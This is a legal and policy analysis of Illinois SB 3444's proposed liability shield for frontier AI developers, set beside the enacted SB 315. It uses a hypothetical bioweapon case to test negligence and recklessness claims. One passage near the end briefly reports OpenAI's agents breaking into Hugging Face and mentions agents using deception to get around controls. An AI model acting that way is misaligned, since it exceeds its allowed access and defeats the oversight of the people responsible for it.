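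The two representatives introduced a formal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (LegiScan, 2026), on 23 July, with two more sponsors from each party. According to a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the bill would set transparency and independent assessment requirements for companies that invest heavily in AI research and development. The House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan lists no later action. If Congress passed the bill in that form, its requirements would almost certainly overlap with SB 3444's, and the Illinois shield, if it had become law, would lapse.

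## Which lawsuits would the shield have stopped?

Under SB 3444, a developer that meets the bill's conditions "shall not be held liable for critical harms." Victims could then win only by showing that the developer caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill does not limit this protection to any type of claim, whereas the damages cap in the Illinois Supreme Court case *Best v. Taylor Machine Works* (1997) covered injury suits "based on negligence, or product liability based on any theory or doctrine." A judge would probably read "liable" at least that broadly, so the shield would block strict liability and warranty claims as well as negligence claims. No court has interpreted SB 3444, so any application of Illinois cases to it is an inference.

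### One attack, three claims

Suppose five people use a frontier model to make a dangerous virus and release it at a convention in Chicago, killing 300 people. The developer had run every test in its published protocol and published its transparency report on time. But it had not tested whether people with basic laboratory training could make such a virus with the model's help, as a careful developer would have done. The protocol didn't include that test, so the developer meets the publication conditions.

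Without the shield, the families could sue for negligence. They would have to overcome the usual rule that a company has no duty to protect people from a stranger's crimes. They would also need to prove that the skipped test would have revealed the danger and led to a fix that stopped this group. The developer's published protocol would help them show that the attack was foreseeable, because it includes a plan for preventing biological attacks.

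If the families won, what each defendant owed would depend on how the jury divided the fault. In Illinois, a defendant with less than 25% of the fault owes only its own share of the nonmedical damages, though it can still owe all the medical expenses. In *Unzicker v. Kraft*, an injury case, the jury assigned Kraft 1% of the fault and found $788,000 in nonmedical damages, so Kraft's share of the nonmedical damages was $7,880.

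If each family in the virus case lost $5 million, including $100,000 in medical bills, a developer with 20% of the fault would owe up to $1.08 million per family, or $324 million in total. With 25% of the fault, it could owe the full $1.5 billion. The attackers' share of the fault would count only if they were parties to the case, so the families might sue the developer alone, and the developer would want to bring the attackers in. With the shield, the developer would owe nothing for negligence.

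In a strict product liability claim, the families would not have to prove that the developer was careless, but they would have to show that the model is a product and that its design was defective. NetChoice (2026), a technology industry trade association, objected to treating AI systems as products in its testimony against an Illinois chatbot liability bill, and argued that the state's fraud and negligence laws already hold bad actors accountable. But SB 3444 would have removed negligence claims in the cases with the most victims. It would also have blocked the strict liability claim, whether or not the model was a product.

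The remaining claim is recklessness. With the shield, the families would need this claim to recover anything from the developer, whereas without the shield they might add it mainly to seek punitive damages, which punish the defendant and come on top of compensation.

| Claim against the developer | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Possible, but duty and causation are hard to prove | Blocked |
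| Strict product liability | Uncertain, because the model may not be a product | Blocked |
| Recklessness | Possible, with evidence of what the company knew | Still possible |

### What would count as reckless

SB 3444 does not define "recklessly." In civil cases, Illinois judges usually call the idea "willful and wanton conduct." A statute protecting local governments defines this as a deliberate intention to cause harm, or "an utter indifference to or conscious disregard for the safety of others." A judge would probably start with cases under that statute, although they involve schools and parks rather than technology companies.

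Illinois courts set a high bar for proving conscious disregard. In *Barr v. Cunningham* (2017), a ball injured a 15-year-old's eye during floor hockey at school. Safety goggles were in the equipment closet, in the same bucket as the balls, but the teacher had not told anyone to wear them. She had, however, chosen plastic sticks and soft balls, and had banned high sticking and other dangerous play. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled that someone who takes some precautions, even insufficient ones, has not shown conscious disregard, and it did not let a jury decide the case.

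The Illinois Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Cohen v. Chicago Park District* (2017). A cyclist fell after his wheel caught in a crack in Chicago's Lakefront Trail. The park district had known about the crack for weeks and could have put up a barrier, but it had inspected the crack and ordered a repair. The majority held that treating this conduct as willful and wanton would make that standard the same as negligence. One justice dissented, partly because this was the only trail repair classified as an emergency that year.

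These rulings would help almost any developer that qualified for SB 3444's shield. To qualify by publishing, a developer must have written a safety protocol and followed it until release. Both are precautions, so the documents that satisfy the publication conditions would also be evidence that the developer wasn't reckless.

The families' best answer would be that a court must judge a precaution against the danger. The Illinois Supreme Court contrasted *Barr* with an earlier case about a student who suffered a spinal cord injury on a mini-trampoline. In that case, the risk of catastrophic injury was well known and the program had not followed any of the gymnastics federation's safety guidelines, so a jury could consider whether its conduct was willful and wanton. A developer's protocol would probably show that the developer knew a biological attack was possible. That evidence would matter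 because *Barr* and *Cohen* both relied partly on the absence of earlier injuries, and there may have been no earlier attack.

The result would depend heavily on why the developer skipped the test. The likely findings below are inferences from these cases.

| What the company's files show | Likely finding |
|---|---|
| Nobody thought of the test | Negligence |
| A scientist proposed it, but a manager sincerely believed the other tests were enough | Probably negligence, as in *Barr* |
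| An earlier test went badly, and managers who understood the danger canceled the follow-up to meet a release date | Probably recklessness |
| Staff warned that the model was guiding novices through the hardest steps, and managers did nothing | Recklessness |

The last row resembles a case that the Illinois Supreme Court distinguished in *Cohen*. A 30-foot metal fence had lain beside a play area for three months, and the park district had allegedly done nothing about it.

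The most useful evidence would be test results, staff warnings, messages about the release date, and records of who approved the release. Reports of near misses would also help, such as one about a user the company had caught asking for help with a virus. Families could usually get this evidence only through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents.

An older definition, from *Brown v. Illinois Terminal*, would make the families' task much easier, but a judge would be unlikely to adopt it for SB 3444. It includes a failure to discover a danger "through recklessness or carelessness" when ordinary care would have revealed it, which describes a skipped test well. But if carelessness were enough, the distinction between recklessness and negligence would nearly disappear, and the bill depends on that distinction.

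The bill also requires the developer to have recklessly caused "the critical harms," which leaves open how large a risk it must have ignored. Suppose its managers knew the model could help someone poison a few people, but never imagined 300 deaths. The developer could argue that it did not recklessly cause a critical harm. The families could reply that it ignored a deadly risk of the same kind, and that *Barr* does not require earlier incidents to involve the same specific injury.

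A similar problem arises if one employee knows that the model can design the virus and another knows that a safety filter is broken. The bill does not specify whether a court may combine what they know or must find one person who understood the whole danger.

Anat Lior, the Drexel law professor who called the standard uncommon for highly dangerous activities, told Munis that the drafters were "setting the bar very low" for developers. Lior also expected intentional conduct involving AI to be very hard to prove. Victims could try to prove recklessness instead, but *Barr* and *Cohen* suggest this would be hard too.

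Illinois has other laws that remove liability for negligence. The Illinois Supreme Court's *Lebron v. Gottlieb Memorial Hospital* (2010) lists several, including protections for medical volunteers, emergency medical providers, and landowners who let the public use their land for free. These laws mostly encourage rescue, free services, or public access. SB 3444 would have given similar protection to companies selling a product, which supports Lior's point that the standard is unusual in this setting.

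### Who would have to prove it

SB 3444 does not specify whether victims must prove recklessness or the developer must prove its absence. This would matter most when there is little evidence, for example if nobody recorded why the test was skipped, because the side with the burden of proof would then lose.

The wording favors the victims because it makes the absence of recklessness a condition of the shield. A developer is protected "if the developer did not intentionally or recklessly cause" the harm and published the documents, and a party claiming an immunity usually has to show that it meets the conditions.

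The closest Illinois precedent is the state Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *James v. Geneva Nursing & Rehabilitation Center, LLC*. Families of residents who died of COVID-19 sued a nursing home, which claimed immunity from negligence claims under the governor's emergency order. The court held that the home would be immune only if it could show it was "rendering assistance" to the state at the time.

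The emergency order, however, gave immunity "unless it is established" that willful misconduct caused the death. The local government statute also uses "unless," and in *Barr* the student had the burden of proving willful and wanton conduct. SB 3444 has no such exception and makes the absence of recklessness part of the main condition. The families could argue that this difference puts the burden on the developer.

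The developer would answer that plaintiffs normally have to prove a defendant's state of mind, and that a company can't easily prove that none of its employees ignored a risk. A judge might well compromise by making the developer prove publication and the victims prove recklessness. That arrangement would be familiar, but it isn't the most natural reading of the bill.

The order in which a judge rules on the claims could matter almost as much. In the Illinois Appellate Court's *Hatteberg v. Cundiff* (2012), a volunteer firefighter hit a couple's car while responding to an emergency. The trial judge dismissed the negligence claims because of an immunity, then ended the willful and wanton claims before trial. Under SB 3444, a judge could likewise dismiss the families' negligence claims first, then end their remaining claims before trial.

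The process can also be slow. The residents in *James* died in the spring of 2020, and the trial court paused discovery while the nursing home appealed. In October 2024, the Illinois Supreme Court sent the case back to determine whether the home had been rendering assistance. A similar appeal over SB 3444 could delay the families' access to the records they need to prove recklessness.

### Who else the victims could sue

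The shield protects only developers, so the families could still sue the five attackers. The families would have a strong case, but the attackers probably couldn't pay 300 families.

The shield would not have covered a company that only deployed the model in its own product. That company would have been a better target for a lawsuit if it had been careless, for example by removing safety filters. SB 3590, the rival product liability bill, would have made deployers easier to sue by treating them as developers if they made a material and substantial change to the product. SB 3444 would have left their liability as it was.

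A deployer that paid the families might try to recover part of the money from the developer. Illinois allows such "contribution" claims between parties responsible for the same injury. LexPlug's *Ziarko v. Soo Line Railroad* explains that even a reckless defendant can seek contribution from a negligent one, as long as the reckless defendant did not act intentionally. SB 3444 does not mention contribution. Illinois courts have allowed these claims despite some immunities but not others, so the deployer might have to pay the developer's share as well as its own.

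The families might also sue the manager who canceled the test. The emergency management law in *James* protects a company and "any employee or agent" of it. SB 3444 protects a "person or organization" that has trained a frontier model, and does not mention employees. The manager could claim to be a person who trained the model, but that is a strained description of an employee of the company that trained it. If a court rejected that argument, the families could sue the manager for negligence, though the developer might agree to pay any damages.

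Claims over events below the bill's thresholds would proceed under ordinary law. Even in a large attack, some claims against the developer might survive. Someone who caught the virus used in the attack and recovered in three days could argue that the shield does not apply because they were not seriously injured. The owner of a contaminated hotel could argue the same if property damage was far below $1 billion. If these arguments succeeded, people who were mildly ill could sue for negligence, but the families of the dead could not. The developer would reply that the shield covers everything that results from the attack. That reading would produce a less odd result, but the bill's text supports it less clearly.

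### Federal claims, prosecutions and the Attorney General

The Illinois shield can't block claims under federal law. But most claims over deaths and injuries arise under state law, and a federal court would have to apply the shield to them when Illinois law governed. To avoid the shield, the families would need a separate federal claim. The Anti-Terrorism Act might provide one if a designated foreign terrorist organization planned the attack, but a company is liable for aiding such an attack only if it knowingly gave substantial assistance, which a developer that merely skipped a test would not have done.

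The shield's effect on criminal charges is less clear because SB 3444 uses the word "liable," not "civilly liable." The emergency management law in *James* uses the narrower phrase, so a developer could argue that the Illinois drafters meant to cover criminal liability too. A judge would probably reject this argument, since "held liable" usually refers to civil cases. The dispute would rarely matter because involuntary manslaughter in Illinois requires recklessness, and the shield does not cover reckless developers. Illinois also cannot block prosecutions by the federal government or another state.

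The word "liable" is not limited to private lawsuits either, so the shield could affect some cases brought by the Illinois Attorney General. The result would probably depend on what each case was about:

- **The state's own losses.** If the Attorney General sued to recover the cost of treating victims and decontaminating buildings, the developer could argue that this would make it liable for a critical harm. The shield would probably block the claim.
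- **False advertising.** A developer that had falsely promised that its model could not help make weapons could face penalties under the state's consumer fraud law. That claim would concern the false promise and would not require any deaths, so it would probably survive.
- **A court order to change the product.** An order to fix a safety filter does not require the developer to pay for past harm. The shield would probably not prevent it, especially before an attack, when there is no critical harm to be liable for.

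No court or commentator appears to have addressed these cases under SB 3444. The drafters could have avoided most of the uncertainty by referring to civil damages.

### When the victims live in different states

SB 3444 counts victims anywhere, but Illinois law would not necessarily govern all their claims. If the attackers released the virus in three cities and killed 120 people in Illinois, 100 in Indiana and 80 in California, all 300 deaths would count toward the bill's threshold, but the shield might block only some of the families' negligence claims.

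Illinois courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the issue. In an injury case, they normally start with the state where the injury happened, then consider whether another state has a stronger connection, based on factors such as where the defendant acted and where the parties live. In *Townsend v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (2007), the Illinois Supreme Court applied Michigan law to a Michigan boy's injury from a lawn tractor, even though Sears was based in Illinois.

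Under that approach, an Illinois judge would probably apply the shield to the 120 Illinois deaths and use Indiana and California law for the others. The shield would then mainly limit claims over harm in Illinois, while most of the companies likely to benefit are based in California. The legislature could have told Illinois judges to apply the shield to every case before them, subject to constitutional limits, but SB 3444 contains no such instruction.

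The Illinois families might try to avoid the shield by suing in California. Under California's rules for choosing which state's law applies, a judge would compare the two states' interests and decide whose policy would suffer more if the other state's law applied. The families could argue that California has a strong interest in the safety decisions of companies based there, while the developer could argue that Illinois has the right to decide how much liability a company faces for injuries in Illinois.

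California precedent gives the developer some support. In a 2010 asbestos case, the California Supreme Court applied an Oklahoma time limit that protected the defendant, because the exposure had happened in Oklahoma, even though the plaintiff had since moved to California. The result isn't certain, because the families in the virus case could argue that the developer made its decisions in California. But moving the lawsuit there would not automatically defeat the shield.

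Deciding where the injury happened can also be hard. A guest infected at the Chicago convention might fly home and die in Ohio. A court would probably treat Illinois as the place of injury if the infection occurred there, but the victim's home state would still have an interest in the case. With hundreds of victims, these disputes could take years.

### Would the shield have been constitutional?

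The Illinois constitution prohibits a "special" law when a general one could apply. According to the Illinois Supreme Court, the clause prevents legislators from favoring a select group without a sound, reasonable basis. No court has considered whether SB 3444 would violate it.

*Best* is the families' most useful precedent. Vernon Best was burned over 40% of his body when a forklift collapsed and its hydraulic fluid caught fire. A 1995 law limited damages for pain, disfigurement and similar losses to $500,000. Best argued that the cap penalized the most severely injured people and arbitrarily benefited the companies that had injured them. The court agreed and struck down the cap.

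The families could make both arguments against SB 3444. The shield would protect a negligent AI developer after 300 deaths, but not a negligent chemical company or an equally careless maker of a smaller model. It would also bar negligence claims only when there were at least 100 victims. The Illinois Supreme Court has struck down a time limit that protected architects and contractors but not other potential defendants in construction cases. It has also rejected the argument that lawmakers may draw an arbitrary distinction because reform can happen "one step at a time."

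The developer would have several good answers. Courts presume that laws are constitutional, and the test in *Best* was whether the distinction was rationally related to a legitimate state interest. Judges don't ask whether the policy is wise, and challengers can't win just by showing that legislators got their facts wrong. The legislature also has broad power to change the common law.

SB 3444's defenders could argue that singling out huge disasters is rational because those are the most likely to bankrupt a developer or make it uninsurable. They could also cite the state's interest in attracting business. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) reports that a number of companies have left Illinois, commonly citing its litigation climate and lack of tort reform. The bill also requires safety documents in return for the shield. A law that favors one type of defendant can survive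 a legal challenge. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld a law protecting the Chicago Transit Authority from liability for failing to prevent third parties' crimes, though the authority is a public body.

These reasons might not be enough. The law in *Best* included 18 legislative findings, many of them about the costs of damages awards, and the court still struck it down. The court objected to placing the entire burden of any savings on one class of injured people. SB 3444 contains no findings, and the victims it affects would lose their whole negligence claim. The threshold of 100 looks like the bill's weakest point, because a rule meant to prevent bankruptcy could be based on the size of the damages instead of the number of people hurt. The families would have a credible case, but the rational basis test makes the result hard to predict.

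*Lebron* is less useful to them than it first appears because the Illinois Supreme Court decided it under the separation of powers, not the ban on special laws. The 2010 decision struck down caps on damages for pain and similar losses in medical malpractice cases, which were $500,000 for doctors and $1 million for hospitals. The court held that the caps interfered with judges' power to reduce an excessive jury award based on the facts of a case, because they forced judges to reduce any larger award to the limit whatever the facts were.

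SB 3444 would prevent the developer from being liable for negligence, rather than reduce a jury's award. The defendants in *Lebron* had warned that striking down the caps would endanger laws of this kind, including the protections for medical volunteers and landowners. The Illinois Supreme Court declined to rule on those laws, but observed that none of them required a judge to cut an award for pain and similar losses to a fixed limit. SB 3444 would not require that either. A bill that blocked the entire negligence claim might therefore survive under *Lebron*, even though one that capped each family's damages for pain and similar losses at $1 million would probably fail.

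## What happened to the bill, and what did Illinois enact instead?

SB 3444 never received a vote in committee or on the Senate floor. The official record, the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Model Safety* (2026), lists no amendments and no steps after 22 May 2026. The timeline below also includes the bill's hearing, which is missing from the record.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 February | Senator Cunningham files the bill, which goes to the Committee on Assignments |
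| 17 February | The Committee on Assignments sends it to the Executive Committee |
| 18 February | It moves to the AI and Social Media subcommittee |
| 13 March | New committee deadline: 27 March |
| 27 March | New deadline: 24 April |
| 9 April | The subcommittee hears testimony on it and several other AI bills |
| 24 April | New deadline: 15 May |
| 15 May | New deadline: 22 May |
| 22 May | It returns to the Committee on Assignments under Rule 3-9(a) |

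Cunningham chaired the subcommittee considering his bill. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Rules of the Senate of the One Hundred Fourth General Assembly*, a chair decides which bills a committee takes up and orders the votes on them, so Cunningham could have called a vote on SB 3444, but apparently never did.

The repeated deadlines are weak evidence that anyone was trying to save the bill, because the Senate President sets deadlines and can replace them at any time. SB 3312, a rival bill from Senator Mary Edly-Allen, had the same four deadlines and went back to the Committee on Assignments on the same day, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026). But SB 3312 gained ten co-sponsors between 10 April and 14 May, while the legislative tracker BillTrack50 (2026) lists only one sponsor for SB 3444.

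### What Rule 3-9(a) does

Under Rule 3-9(a), a bill automatically returns to the Committee on Assignments if a standing committee has not reported it to the full Senate by the deadline. This doesn't happen if the Senate suspends the deadline or the Committee on Assignments grants a written exception in advance. The return requires no vote or stated reason, so the last entry in SB 3444's record doesn't mean that senators rejected the bill.

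The bill can't move without help from the Senate's leaders, because the Committee on Assignments decides which bills other committees get to consider. The Senate President appoints four of its six members, and the Minority Leader appoints the other two. Under the Illinois General Assembly's rules, in even-numbered years the committee may send on only budget bills and measures it considers emergencies or of substantial importance to the operation of government. That limit is loose because the committee makes the judgment itself, and it sent SB 3444 on in February.

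A sponsor can also force a bill out of committee with a discharge motion. The motion needs signatures from three-fifths of the senators in each party's caucus, and everyone who signs must be a sponsor of the bill. SB 3444 had only one sponsor, far fewer than the motion required.

The bill is technically pending, but it will lapse when the 104th General Assembly ends in January 2027, because Illinois bills do not carry over from one two-year General Assembly to the next. A supporter would then have to file a new bill. Until January, a senator could try to amend another bill to include the same wording, which is how Edly-Allen got her own proposal through.

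### OpenAI's support and Anthropic's opposition

According to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, Cunningham called SB 3444 "an initiative of OpenAI." Legislators use that phrase for a bill an outside group asked them to introduce. The phrase doesn't establish who wrote the text, much of which closely follows New York's RAISE Act.

At the hearing on 9 April, the subcommittee took testimony on a range of AI bills, including several about chatbots and children. Jarrett Catlin of TechNet, a technology industry group, warned that smaller companies struggle to follow a patchwork of state laws, and that some companies might leave Illinois if it became a "compliance outlier." Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety laws, argued that regulation was essential. He said at least three leading developers had disclosed that their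 models might give meaningful help to novices trying to build biological weapons. Neither witness addressed the liability shield, according to Cutinello's report.

OpenAI's testimony in support of SB 3444 also focused on inconsistent state requirements. Quartz (2026) reports that Caitlin Niedermeyer, testifying for the company, objected to them and called for a federal framework. OpenAI spokesperson Jamie Radice said in a separate statement, "We support approaches like this."

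Anthropic came out against the bill the following week. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, told Munis that transparency legislation should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." The phrase overstates the shield, which would not cover recklessness, but it fairly describes the effect the shield would have on most negligence claims after a catastrophe.

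Anthropic opposed the bill against its own legal interests, since it would have qualified for the shield with very little new work. But it had reasons to object. The company has built its reputation on safety, and Munis describes the dispute as part of a continuing feud between the two companies over AI regulation.

Anthropic instead supported SB 3261, another of Edly-Allen's bills. It would have required frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and chatbot companies with at least $25 million, to publish and follow a plan for public safety and child protection. Frontier developers would have had 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people were in imminent danger.

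Outside experts were mostly hostile to SB 3444. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, called it a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time." Experts told Munis in April that the bill was unlikely to pass.

### OpenAI changes its position

In mid-May, Niedermeyer sent the Illinois Senate written testimony about a different bill, SB 315, and in it rejected the central clause of the bill OpenAI had supported a month earlier. "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," Niedermeyer wrote, according to Transformer. Niedermeyer explained that OpenAI had backed SB 3444 because it contributed to a coordinated approach to frontier AI safety and a path toward national standards. The company had been "silent" on the safe harbor, and some people had taken that as an endorsement.

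Parts of the record fit this explanation. SB 3444 would have recognized European rules, federal testing agreements and other states' laws, and given way to overlapping federal requirements. Niedermeyer's April testimony was about this problem. The April statements from OpenAI that Quartz and Munis quote don't mention the shield.

The explanation is still hard to accept, because the shield is almost the whole bill. Without it, the bill would give developers no reason to publish a protocol or sign a federal testing agreement, and it would harmonize almost nothing. OpenAI was also in a better position than most supporters to object to a clause. If it had asked for the bill, it could have asked Cunningham to remove the shield, or at least stated its reservations when it testified.

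By May, OpenAI's position had clearly changed since April. It endorsed SB 315, which had no liability shield and required annual outside audits. A spokesperson called getting legislation right an iterative process and said the company would do all it could to get SB 315 enacted. Shakeel Hashim of Transformer believed the endorsement was OpenAI's first of third-party audits in a state bill. He was unsure whether the company had come to take the risks more seriously or was "simply reading the room."

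OpenAI's reversal probably wasn't what stopped SB 3444. Senate leaders had already put SB 315 back on the calendar on 7 May. On 13 May, Cunningham led a news conference to announce eight bills, most of them about AI. *Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate artificial intelligence* (Schweikert, 2026) lists all eight, and SB 3444 isn't among them. Cunningham said the package came partly from the April hearings, which lasted nearly 11 hours. By the time SB 3444's last deadline passed on 22 May, Cunningham, its only sponsor, was promoting a different approach.

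### Where SB 315 came from

SB 315 started out as a different bill, which Senate President Don Harmon filed in January 2025 under the title "BUSINESS-TECH." That title is typical of what Illinois legislators call a shell bill, which makes a trivial change to existing law so that they can add new text later.

According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), SB 315 passed the Executive Committee in March 2025, then missed a deadline in April and went back to the Committee on Assignments under Rule 3-9(a). It stayed there for almost 13 months, until 7 May 2026, when the committee returned it to the Senate calendar, ready for a final vote. Edly-Allen filed an amendment containing the AI proposal four days later and took over as chief sponsor the next day. A return under Rule 3-9(a) can therefore be reversed when the Senate's leaders want the bill.

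Sources differ on which of Edly-Allen's earlier bills supplied the new text. Transformer identifies SB 3261, the one Anthropic had supported. But the text has more obvious links to SB 3312, which has the same short title, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, and also directs incident reports to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. SB 3261 would instead have had the Attorney General set up the reporting system.

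SB 315 most likely combines SB 3261 and SB 3312. It includes SB 3261's outside audits and whistleblower protection, neither of which appears in the official summary of SB 3312. It leaves out SB 3261's child safety rules and SB 3312's plan for a public cloud computing service.

Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the House, had proposed mandatory annual outside audits in 2025, before either bill was introduced. His earlier bill, HB 3506, stalled in the House Rules Committee that April, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for HB 3506* (2025).

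### From amendment to law

SB 315 passed the Senate 52-5 on 21 May 2026, ten days after Edly-Allen filed the first amendment, and passed the House 110-0 on 27 May. Cunningham signed on as a co-sponsor the same day.

OpenAI, Anthropic and the Secure AI Project supported the bill. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that several technology trade groups opposed it, including the American Innovators Network, which is backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

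The main dispute was about audits. TechNet's Ninia Linero told senators that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Didech answered that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). An auditor can easily check whether a company ran a test it had promised to run. Linero's objection is stronger for the detailed assessment of internal controls that the law also requires, because deciding whether those controls are adequate takes more judgment.

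Later amendments clarified who could act as an auditor, delayed the main duties by a year, and made explicit that the bill gives private citizens no new right to sue. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill in Chicago on 6 July, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Illinois enacted the law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws regulating AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

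The law takes effect in two stages. From 1 January 2027, developers must publish transparency reports when they release models, report serious incidents, and follow the whistleblower rules. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state. The duties to publish and follow a safety framework and to hire an auditor begin on 1 January 2028. The delay weakens one of the 2027 duties, because a large developer's transparency report must summarize the risk assessments it did under its framework, and Illinois won't require a framework for another year. In practice, though, California's law already requires one.

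### The two texts compared

The table compares SB 3444 as filed with the final text of SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | SB 3444 (not enacted) | SB 315 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations, or a compute cost above $100 million | Over 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| Companies with duties | None, unless they want the shield | All frontier developers have some; those with revenue above $500 million have many more |
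| People harmed | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | More than 50 killed or seriously injured in a single incident |
| Property | At least $1 billion of damage | More than $1 billion of damage or loss in a single incident |
| Safety document | Summary of seven topics; the developer must follow it until release | Framework on ten topics; the developer must follow it at all times |
| Changes to that document | No rule | Publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
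| Report at release | Summary of test results | Basic facts about the model; large developers add summaries of risk assessments |
| Outside audit | None | Every year, for large developers |
| Incident reports | None | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Penalties | None stated | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
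| New right for victims to sue | None | None |
| Existing liability | Removed for critical harms, unless the developer was reckless or acted intentionally | Unchanged |

SB 315 requires developers to follow their frameworks at all times, which closes one of the largest gaps in SB 3444. That bill would have let a developer cut back its promised monitoring after release and keep the liability shield. From 2028, breaking such a promise would violate SB 315. The annual audit might reveal the violation, and the Attorney General could seek a penalty even if no one had been hurt.

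SB 315 also makes it harder for a developer to weaken or hide its commitments. A developer that deleted an inconvenient test shortly before a release would have to publish the change and justify it. A developer that redacts a document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The auditor is entitled to see the unredacted text. It can't have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee can't depend on what it finds.

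The two bills also differ on models that a company still uses only internally. SB 3444's conditions were almost entirely about release, while SB 315 requires large developers to send the state summaries of any catastrophic risk assessments they make of internal use, normally every three months. But SB 315's duty to report incidents is narrow. If the law had been in force in July, OpenAI would probably have had to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, only if the agents had used deception to get around the company's controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

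Both bills let federal rules substitute for the state's. Under SB 3444, a developer with a protocol only had to sign a suitable testing agreement. SB 315 lets a developer follow a federal standard instead of the state's if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict and requires outside audits. The developer counts as compliant only to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and failing to meet it violates the Illinois law.

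SB 315 also has weaknesses. Like SB 3444, it sets no minimum level of safety. Each developer chooses its own risk thresholds, and the auditor checks only whether it has kept its commitments, not whether they are adequate. The civil penalties are also tiny for the companies they cover. By Epoch AI's figures, the maximum fine for a first violation is less than Anthropic recently spent on computing every 15 minutes. The penalties apply only to large developers, so a startup that had trained a frontier model would break the law by failing to report a deadly incident, but would face no fine under it.

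SB 315's audit requirement may still influence federal law. Transformer argued in late May that safety campaigners would no longer accept a federal bill without one. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a draft federal bill in early June that required regular outside audits, but they had been negotiating since before SB 315 passed.

### Why "no right to sue" is not immunity

Section 25 of SB 315 provides that nothing in the law creates "a private right of action associated with violations of this Act." This differs from the protection that SB 3444 offered, but the two can sound alike, and Legal Examiner's headline, *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm*, is easy to misread as describing the same protection.

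A private right of action is a right to sue someone for breaking a particular law. Legislators sometimes create one expressly, and when a law doesn't mention one, Illinois judges sometimes conclude that the legislature intended one. Section 25 prevents judges from drawing that conclusion about SB 315. It doesn't affect claims that people could already bring, and Section 30 confirms that the law's duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law."

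Suppose a developer's framework promises a test for help with nerve agents. The developer carelessly skips the test, and a user makes a nerve agent with the model's help and kills 150 people. The families might consider two different claims:

- **"You broke SB 315, so you owe us damages."** This claim fails, because only the Attorney General can enforce the law. Any penalty goes to a state fund, not to the families.
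- **"You were careless, and your carelessness killed our relatives."** This is an ordinary negligence claim, which doesn't depend on SB 315. The families can bring it, though they still have to prove duty and causation.

The first claim would also fail under SB 3444. The shield could block the second claim too if the developer qualified for protection in a way that didn't depend on keeping its promise, such as by signing the EU's code of practice.

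SB 315 may make the negligence claim easier to prove. The framework would show which dangers the developer knew about, and the audit report might show that the developer had skipped the test. Illinois courts generally let juries treat the violation of a safety law as evidence of negligence. A developer could argue that Section 25 bars this use of a violation. The families would have a good answer, because they would be using the violation as evidence for an existing claim, not suing over it.

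Section 30 provides only that SB 315's own duties do not affect existing rights, so a later law could still take those rights away by adding a shield. If the legislature passed a new version of SB 3444 next year, the two laws could operate together. A developer that violated its framework after releasing a model might then pay the state $1 million and still owe nothing to the victims of a catastrophe.

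## Is disclosure a fair exchange for protection from liability?

SB 3444 would have taken most legal claims away from victims of the worst AI disasters in return for giving the public two safety documents. Few people have defended that exchange in detail. OpenAI supported the bill in April but disowned the shield in May, and its testimony was mostly about consistent regulation. The best case for the shield therefore has to come from wider debates about liability and new technology.

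### Consistent rules across states

At a later hearing, Zack Kahn of the American Innovators Network went further than TechNet, which had argued that differing state laws burden small companies. He predicted that a patchwork of state standards wouldn't slow down the largest companies but would "kill the startups who are trying to out-innovate them" (Axios, *Illinois lawmakers debate new AI guardrails*, 2026). SB 3444 would have eased this problem by accepting European rules, federal testing agreements or another state's law in place of its own conditions.

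A bill can recognize other governments' rules without removing anyone's liability. Industry witnesses advised Illinois to copy other states' laws, according to Capitol News Illinois. Neither California's frontier AI law nor New York's contains a liability shield, so SB 3444 would have made Illinois the exception. OpenAI now praises the laws without shields. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) credits California, New York and Illinois with moving the country toward a common baseline.

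Gabriel Weil, the law professor who criticized SB 3444 in April, gives a broader reply to the patchwork argument in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025). He points out that the basic elements of negligence are much the same in every state, and that strict liability gives companies no compliance rules to track. He is right about compliance rules but overstates how uniform liability law would be. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that would make developers liable for some AI conduct that would be a tort if a human did it, provided that neither the user nor any company that modified the system intended or could have foreseen it. If it became law, a developer would face different liability in Rhode Island and Illinois. Weil accepts that there is a case for federal liability rules, which would deal with the inconsistency much better than a shield in one state.

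### Losses too large or uncertain to insure

A company can plan for a risk more easily if it can insure against it, but AI catastrophes are hard to insure. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, say this is because insurers have no stable record of past losses to set prices from, and because one disaster could exceed any single insurer's capital. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that even the best-insured companies in any industry have no more than about $20 billion of coverage. Trout also expects existing policies to exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure.

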